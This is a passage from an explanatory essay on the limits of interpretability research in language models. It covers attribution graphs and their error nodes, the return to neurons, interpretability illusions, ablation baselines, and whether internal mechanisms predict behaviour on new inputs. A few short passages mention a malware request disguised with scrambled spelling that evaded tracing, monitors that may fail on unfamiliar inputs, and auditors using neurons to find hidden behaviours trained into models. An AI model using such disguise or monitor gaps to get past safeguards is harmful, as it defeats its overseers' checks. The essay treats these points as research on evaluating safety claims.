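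After a great deal of work on one type of sentence in one small model, Wang and colleagues reported that removing some combinations of heads still affected the circuit and the model very differently. They also listed as unexplained why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

By 2025, Anthropic had a method that researchers could apply to any prompt, in a much larger model, without choosing a task in advance. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP blocks with a network called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP blocks' outputs instead of reproducing its own input. Each feature reads the running list of numbers at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model has features in place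 of neurons but keeps the original attention heads.

In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at a typical token. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. On the rest, errors that built up from layer to layer changed the prediction. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the match rate would probably have been higher on ordinary text, which contains many easily predicted words.

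To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the errors by hand. They run the original model and record the difference between what each MLP block really contributed and what the transcoder predicted:

$$m_k = \hat{m}_k + e_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the contribution of the block in layer $k$, $\hat{m}_k$ is the part that the features reproduce, and $e_k$ is the remainder. The corrected model adds $e_k$ back in and fixes the attention weights at their values on that prompt, so its output exactly matches the original's.

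An attribution graph shows how a model produced a particular output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for what the features leave out. Each connection has a value showing how much one node adds to another. For example, the test model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features for saying each word's first letter, and meet at features for saying "DAG".

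Error nodes have effects but no causes in the graph. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. A full graph is also far too large to read, so they prune it to roughly a tenth of its nodes, which loses about another 20% of the behaviour explained.

It is harder to score how much a person learns from the graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they are a poor guide to how well the method works on a random prompt.

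One of the failures involved a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They point out that the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the transcoder on. That is a reasonable explanation, but people who try to get round a model's safeguards write unusual prompts on purpose.

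Besides having larger error nodes, the graphs don't explain why a head attended where it did, because the method fixes the attention weights. On a prompt in which "Aunt Sally" appears and then "Aunt" appears again, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It omits the induction heads, the best-understood mechanism in the field. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain the output. For example, Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and it may invent an answer when something wrongly suppresses them.

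### Are error nodes knobs?

An error node resembles a knob in a weapons code, since it makes a calculation match a measurement without explaining anything. It is worse in one way, because a knob should keep the same setting from test to test, while an error node takes a new value on every prompt. The corrected model always agrees with the original, so its agreement is no evidence for the explanation. It also cannot be used to forecast the output for a new prompt, because finding the error requires running the original model on that prompt.

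But an error node reveals much more about what an explanation leaves out than a knob does. One multiplier in a weapons code can offset several mistakes at once, and nobody can tell from its value how much physics is missing. Researchers can see every error node, calculate its influence on the output, and distrust a graph in which error nodes dominate. Unlike a knob with no physical meaning, an error node also records something the model did, and a better transcoder may turn part of it into features.

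However, the error is easy to underestimate. In Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average normalised error of 21.7%, which might suggest that the explanation is about four-fifths complete. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) objected to reading similar scores for sparse autoencoders this way. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a language model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

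Part of the trouble is the baseline. Suppose that a model's loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts text, is 2.0. It rises to 10 if someone sets a whole layer's activations to zero, and to 2.4 if they use an autoencoder's reconstruction instead. A common score is the fraction of the damage that the autoencoder avoids:

$$\frac{10 - 2.4}{10 - 2.0} = 95\%$$

Zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison, and most of the training may have gone into reducing the loss by the last few tenths. Leo Gao, another researcher, basically agreed with Bushnaq. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but noted that converting a loss into an equivalent amount of computing power is hard, so the "tenth or hundredth" is very approximate.

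### Back to neurons

Explanations built from neurons need no error term, because neurons are parts of the network itself. Researchers had largely abandoned neurons for learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that abandoning them had been a mistake, or at least premature.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones, set the others to their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its behaviour on this task almost perfectly. Setting those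 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of the behaviour.

Earlier comparisons had found that circuits needed many more neurons than autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to examining neurons after an MLP block's second matrix had mixed them together. Circuits were about 100 times smaller when they examined the neurons before this mixing. They closed the remaining gap with a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. However, the attention heads kept running during the test, and identifying 200 important neurons does not yet explain what those neurons do.

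In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a bolder claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand about 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI, using cruder tools on an older model, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

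Cammarata thinks that researchers often mistook neurons that had developed in stages for neurons that mixed unrelated things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that its responses were unrelated. If he is right that most cases are like this, superposition explains much less than the field has assumed. He warns that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

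The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence. The researchers had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, then tested the descriptions in two ways. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This test covered strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

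Predicting activations is an achievement, but a judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags as activating a neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. It will flag 95 of the 100, along with 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2% of the passages it flags will actually activate the neuron.

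Anthropic's study in November looked at what neurons contribute to the output rather than what activates them. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds some multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's running sum. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are otherwise unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

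They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to it. This makes the neurons easier to interpret, but an explanation of the fact has to include all of them and how they combine.

One way to estimate how many neurons a full account of a single prediction would need is to drop the weakest activations and measure how much the model's loss rises. Tigges and colleagues dropped the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the number is what matters to a person who has to follow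 the computation. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

### Ninety per cent, or a hundredth of one per cent

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center responded to Cammarata's essay by estimating that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

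The two percentages differ by a factor of about 9,000 but are compatible, because they are shares of different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have one main function. Hilton's figure is a share of the whole model's workings, including how neurons affect each other and the attention heads.

Connections alone can produce a difference of this size. A model with 459,000 neurons has about 105 billion pairs of neurons. Suppose researchers had good descriptions of 90% of the neurons. Tracing 10 million connections between them would be an enormous amount of work, but it would cover only about 0.01% of the pairs. Most pairs probably matter very little, so this is an unfair way to measure understanding, and Hilton may have had another in mind. But it shows that researchers could describe nearly all of a model's parts and still know almost nothing about how they work together. Cammarata concedes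 that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Explanations also need to be precise. "Active on text about Colorado" may fairly describe a neuron's main job, but it doesn't specify how active the neuron will be on a given sentence, or what happens when it is weakly active in a sentence about something else. On Bushnaq's scale, an explanation that predicted text only as well as a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power would count as 0.01%, even if every neuron had a sensible label.

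Other methods cover different shares. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They describe these concepts as a small, privileged set on top of much more automatic processing. Viswanath, a commenter on their work, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the method reads less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude.

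Potts's objection probably matters most to anyone who wants laws of behaviour, because labels only help people interpret neurons one at a time.

### Why a good average says little about rare behaviour

An explanation that correctly predicts what a model does on 99.9% of inputs could still miss every instance of a dangerous behaviour that occurs on 1 input in 10,000. In a million inputs, the explanation would be wrong about 1,000 and the dangerous behaviour would occur on 100, so all 100 could be among the errors.

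In general, if an explanation is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs and the behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$, then the share of the behaviour that it misses can be as large as

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{p}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $p = 0.0001$, the ratio $\varepsilon/p$ is 10, so the score doesn't guarantee that the explanation catches any of the cases. To be sure of catching half of them, the explanation would have to be right on 99.995% of inputs. Predicting that the model never does this would be right on 99.99%.

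Scores based on loss are no better, because they can hide rare failures. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.0, and removing some neurons ruins its predictions on 1 token in 10,000, adding 5 to the loss on each of those tokens. The average rises by only 0.0005. A researcher who tolerates a rise of 2.9%, or 0.058, could miss more than 100 failures of this size.

If a behaviour occurs on 1 in 10,000 inputs, a test of 1,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 inputs. A system that handles 10 million requests a day would show the behaviour about 1,000 times daily.

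An explanation that is right about 99.9% of all inputs is probably right about a smaller share of the dangerous ones, because its errors are unlikely to fall evenly. Sparse autoencoders learn common features first, because these reduce the average error most. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah noted that an autoencoder with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that Claude also knew about small coffee shops there. He inferred that at least 100 times as many features might exist, and thought that the rarest might be the great majority and impossible to find without a major advance. Returning to neurons may avoid this problem, but people and AI agents still describe a neuron from the texts they have seen it respond to.

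testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related point in reply to Goodfire. One of the original hopes for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had come across it, including in new domains. Good descriptions of what neurons do on familiar text are only indirect evidence about that.

In Wang and colleagues' completeness test, the circuit looked complete when tested on random sets of heads, but a deliberate search found sets for which it was badly incomplete. Deliberate search also works for rare behaviour if researchers have some idea of what to look for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into models, which is useful even though it can't show that there are no others.

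### From "this causes Y" to "it will never do X"

A researcher can show that a component causes a behaviour by finding some inputs on which changing the component changes the behaviour, without understanding the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues did not need to understand the MLP blocks to establish that name mover heads copy names, and no later discovery about those blocks will make that false for the sentences they tested.

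"The model will never do X" is a claim about every input and every route through the network that could lead to X, so one overlooked route is enough to refute it. Someone who knew only about the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small might have predicted that the model couldn't pick the right name without them. That prediction would have been wrong, because other heads that normally do something else can take over. Similarly, a developer who disables the circuit behind a dangerous behaviour could wrongly conclude that the model can no longer produce it.

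Researchers can support such a claim without explaining every component if they can limit what the unexplained ones do. If the explained part of a model favours refusal by 6 logits, and everything else together can shift the balance by at most 2, refusal will stay ahead whatever the remainder consists of. But the limit has to hold on all the inputs the claim covers. Researchers can measure an error node on any prompt they run, but this gives them no upper limit for the prompts they haven't run. The disguised malware request suggests that the unexplained part can be much larger on the kind of prompt that a safety claim most needs to cover.

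## How can an explanation pass its tests and still be wrong?

Some explanations pass researchers' tests even though they misdescribe the part of the model they cover. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. An explanation that is merely incomplete can still be right about the part it covers. Illusions are a particular danger to anyone who wants to predict what a model will do in situations that nobody can test in advance, because the mistake may have no visible effect until the model is in such a situation.

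### One neuron, three meanings

BERT, Google's 2018 language model, represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, which we can treat as neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what individual neurons stand for by reading the sentences that activated them most. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each pattern was clear, so anyone who had looked at only one collection of text would probably have accepted that pattern as the neuron's meaning.

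Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the ten that most activated a neuron or ten chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, but in only 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. The researchers also tested random directions, arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons, and both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated these. So a clear pattern is not even evidence that the model uses the neuron as a unit.

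This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The most extreme sentences along a direction will therefore probably resemble one another, even if the direction doesn't represent what they have in common. The four collections also occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in each come from different groups of similar sentences.

Some meanings did carry over. In the novels, about 27% of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers examined showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only about 6% showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

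Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took this precaution when studying neurons that promote one particular next token. For each neuron, it used prompts from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. This reduces the risk of a misleading interpretation, but a neuron could still behave differently on a kind of text that the collection lacks.

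### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network's activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the activations vary most. They can then check whether the network still gives the same answers with the simplified activations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a simplification that passes this check on familiar inputs also passes it on unfamiliar ones.

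Researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models had to predict a closing bracket whose partner was at least ten positions back. They were perfect on new strings that followed familiar patterns of opening and closing, and almost perfect on unfamiliar patterns. When the nesting was deeper than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

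An attention head in the second layer finds the opening bracket that is still unmatched. The researchers reduced its queries and keys from 32 dimensions to four. On familiar patterns, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, their predictions differed considerably more often, although the original was still almost always right. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did badly at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so someone who used it to predict the original's behaviour would have expected failures that didn't occur.

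Another simplification had the opposite error. The researchers made the head attend only to the position with the highest score, instead of spreading some attention over other positions. The simplified model matched the original well on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. In a safety assessment, an overestimate like this is more worrying than an underestimate.

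They found similar gaps in somewhat larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. Simplified models matched the originals more often on Java, the training language, than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. In the worst case, simplifying one head left 75% of predictions unchanged on repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The head appeared to be an induction head, which suggests that a simplified version of even this well-understood mechanism must keep more detail to stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. It is hard to tell in advance which unfamiliar inputs will produce a gap.

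One likely cause is that the researchers chose the four or eight dimensions using 1,000 training strings with at most ten levels. If the model uses some direction mainly to represent depths of 11 or more, activations on these strings will hardly vary in that direction, so the procedure will discard it. Choosing the dimensions from more varied data might help, although the procedure could still discard an important feature that varies little. Researchers can also compare the simplified model with the original on inputs unlike those used to build it. Weapons scientists have a similar problem with codes tuned to old tests, but they can't make this comparison.

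### Patching a single direction

The examples so far involve too little data. An experimenter can also be misled by an intervention that works.

Ordinary activation patching replaces the whole activation of a component. If a feature is a direction within that activation, researchers may want to replace only the amount of that direction. Let $a_b$ be the activation on a base input, $a_s$ the activation on a source input, and $v$ a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

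$$a_b + (v \cdot a_s - v \cdot a_b)\,v$$

which gives the base run the source's value along $v$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone.

Distributed alignment search finds $v$ by training. Researchers first propose a simple algorithm that the model might be using. For the task of choosing between Mary and John, it might be "work out whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". They then adjust $v$ until patching it changes the model's answer in the way that changing "first" to "second" would change the algorithm's answer. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

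$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M_v(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\big]$$

Here $M_v(b_i, s_i)$ is the model's answer to base input $b_i$ after a patch from source input $s_i$, and $A(b_i, s_i)$ is the algorithm's answer after the equivalent change. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A score of 100% means the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every patch the researchers tried.

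Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. Given $x$, it computes three hidden numbers and an output $y$:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The input affects the output only through the third number. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

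If we now patch the direction halfway between the first two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ would have given the same output, but this patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It instead uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to give $h_2$ a value that never occurs when the network runs normally.

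The same thing happened in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. Makelov and colleagues looked at an MLP block between the heads that record the position of the repeated name and the heads that copy the right name. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little. Yet distributed alignment search found a direction in it that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the block's entire activation increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

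When the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. Such a direction can't reflect anything the block learned.

The method worked much better on the running sum of activations, through which all the information at that position must pass. Patching along the direction found there reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that the name-copying heads can't read, and patching the whole activation gave a similar reduction of 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching at bottlenecks like this one and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the final answer.

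Their argument also affects claims about where models store facts. They showed that a common technique for editing a fact, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands, is nearly equivalent to this kind of intervention in many layers of GPT-2 XL. An edit may therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored.

### Is it really an illusion?

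Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that later computation can't read and counts the direction as illusory if most of its effect disappears.

In the copying network, $h_3$ is the right direction. But $h_2$ and $h_3$ both feed the output, so some combinations of changes to them cancel out, and part of the $h_3$ direction counts as unreadable. Without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6, a loss of only 60%. The test therefore makes the right direction look worse than the wrong one. If we first rescale what is left of each direction to length 1, both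 patches give 5, and the test no longer separates them.

Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in this toy network are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates used to describe the hidden numbers swaps the roles of the directions. Their argument about GPT-2 relies more on the comparison with the whole block, the random weights, and evidence that attention heads and MLP blocks do different jobs.

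Wu and colleagues also thought that the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The direction in the MLP block had an interchange intervention accuracy of only 4.2%, which they would call a failure to find anything, compared with around 85% in their own work on another model. A 50% reduction in a model's preference can also mean very little. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5%, a fall to 50.25% would be enough to halve its preference. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts it halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

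Wu and colleagues have the stronger argument on factual recall. The experimenters trained each direction on a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others. Unsurprisingly, training can find some direction that makes a model give one particular answer.

Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues regard the dormant pathway as a real fact about the network, and for someone who wants to control a model, a patch that reliably works is useful whatever the reason. Ignoring the reason is risky when the goal is to predict what the model will do without intervention. A monitor that tracks a direction made up partly of disconnected activity will work only as long as that activity happens to accompany the activity the model uses, and the two may not occur together on an unfamiliar input.

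### When a part does more than the whole

A simple comparison would have revealed the problem with the direction in GPT-2's MLP block, because patching the direction had a large effect but patching the whole block did not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general method and explains why a part can have more effect than the whole.

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. To a first approximation, patching the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, while patching a direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than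 the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by 1.207, and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, patching everything leaves the output unchanged, but patching the new halfway direction still changes it by 0.5, which is another case of the dormant pathway.

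Distributed alignment search usually rewards a larger effect, so it tends to select directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation before the output, patching everything must have exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The learned directions exceeded this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Where a larger effect was clearly possible, theirs was typically 1.6 to 3 times as large as the full effect, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the full effect instead of the largest one, the typical discrepancy fell to 3%.

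Deeper inside six small models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, patching the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were tiny, but some discrepancies at other locations were larger. In one small model processing a film review, patching the whole activation at a verb produced 9% of the effect of changing the review, while patching the learned direction produced 86%. A map based on the learned directions would show the verb as a major part of the mechanism at that layer.

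A simple remedy is to patch the whole activation as well, which requires no training. Researchers can report its effect next to that of the learned patch. If the learned patch has a larger effect, they can treat the difference as a product of the method until they have other evidence.

### How the choice of ablation changes a score

Faithfulness scores depend on the method too, because researchers have to put something in place of whatever they remove.

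Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 4 logits. The circuit contributes 3 of these, and a head outside it contributes 1 on every sentence of the type under study. The circuit's score depends on what researchers substitute for the head's output. If they use zero, the circuit keeps 3 of the 4 logits and scores 75%. If they use the head's average output over similar sentences, this adds back the missing logit and the circuit scores 100%. If they use its average over ordinary text, and that average contributes −1, the total falls to 2 logits and the circuit scores 50%.

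These figures are all calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% from an ablation that used an average over similar sentences, so it can't be compared directly with a score from a different ablation.

A researcher can deal with some of this by choosing the replacement before seeing the results, giving reasons for the choice, and repeating the measurement with other replacements. If the score changes a lot, the spread belongs in the explanation's stated error. A researcher who reported only the most flattering method could raise the score just by choosing a different ablation.

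### Finding features in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can measure how high an interpretability method scores when there is nothing to find. They apply the method to a null model, a network that resembles the real one but lacks whatever the method is supposed to detect.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on several versions with random weights. One version was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every set of weights with random numbers of the same mean and spread, and in a third they did the same but kept the trained embeddings.

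They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote a description of each feature, then used only that description to judge whether tokens marked in a set of passages had activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar.

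The test could still detect a complete absence of structure. In a control version, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The results also depended on model size, with the random versions scoring noticeably lower than the trained one in the smallest models. Earlier work on one-layer transformers had likewise found that such scores could distinguish trained networks from random ones, so a check on small models alone might have wrongly suggested that the scores do so reliably at any size.

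A random network can do this well because it still processes its input consistently. The word "Tuesday" always starts with the same embedding, and the random layers transform it in the same way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a "Tuesday" feature. A description of that feature will be accurate, but the feature reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. Based on experiments with toy data, Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make activations look more like a combination of a few features.

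The trained models did differ in a way that the standard scores did not reflect. In their later layers, features were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract than a single word. In the random models, features tended to be active on only one or a few tokens at every depth.

Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely include randomised versions of a model as a baseline, and develop measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Their advice also applies to descriptions of neurons. A 95% success rate at recognising what activates a neuron is impressive if the same procedure scores 60% on a randomised copy of the model, but much less so if it scores 93%.

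### Many explanations for one small network

Even with good data, careful interventions and a null model, more than one explanation may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations could fit the same network, using networks small enough that they could list the candidates.

In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where in the network.

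They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible selection of neurons and connections, and found 85 cases in which the rest still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. Both algorithms matched the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, in 159 ways in total.

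As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and even these counts leave out some candidates. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave only one candidate either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

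These networks are extremely small, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four operations. A language model has to use the same weights for many tasks, which might rule out more of the alternative explanations. Nobody can check this by listing every possible circuit, because there are far too many.

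Having several explanations isn't necessarily a problem for prediction. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, all 45,500 interpretations of the XOR network give the right output for each of the four possible pairs of inputs. Someone who only wants to predict those outputs doesn't need to know which interpretation is right.

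Two explanations can make the same predictions for every input anyone has tried and different predictions for others. In the bracket experiment, full attention and attention to a single position were nearly interchangeable up to ten levels of nesting, but not beyond. A safety case could depend on a similar difference. Suppose a model refuses requests either because they contain certain words or because it represents them as harmful. Both explanations fit a set of test prompts in which harmful requests always contain those words, but they make opposite predictions about a harmful request with disguised spelling.

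Researchers can still make predictions when rival explanations exist, but a perfect fit to old inputs doesn't prove that an explanation will hold on new ones. Inputs on which the known explanations disagree are informative to test, and the range of predictions gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. Weapons scientists learn something similar when they switch from one equation of state to another. If nobody can run the new situation, researchers can still check whether the known explanations agree about it, but an explanation that nobody has thought of might predict something different.

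## Have known mechanisms predicted behaviour on new kinds of input?

The experiments described so far mostly test explanations by altering the network. A successful patch shows what a model does when someone changes its activations, but people preparing for situations they can't test in advance need to know what the unaltered model will do with an unfamiliar input. Since 2025, a few groups have tried to predict this from findings about models' internals.

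Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability claims should meet the usual scientific standards of being falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and the study of attention patterns, and conclude that none currently meets all three standards. In their view, the study of attention patterns fails to meet any of them.

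### Checking whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They did not try to predict what the model would write. They tried to predict whether its answer would be right after they changed the input in a way that left the task the same. They used five tasks:

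- Names: given a sentence like the one about Mary and John, output the name that occurs only once.
- Prices: judge whether an item's price lies between two others.
- Cities: name the country a city is in.
- Multiple choice: answer exam questions from MMLU, a collection that covers 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter: obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books when asked which book a passage comes from.

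Earlier research had proposed a mechanism, or part of one, for each task. Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model represents each mechanism's key variable. In the names task, this variable is whether the correct name comes first or second.

The researchers' main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose a new input contains the names of two Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters, and the right answer is the first. The researchers copy the position variable from this run into a run on an ordinary sentence about William and Elizabeth, where the right answer is the second name, "Elizabeth". If the model computed "first" properly on the new input, the altered run should produce "William". They repeat this with many ordinary inputs that the model answered correctly. The new input's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of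 these runs that give the answer the proposed mechanism implies. If nearly all of them do, the model's answer to the new input probably came from the usual mechanism and is probably right.

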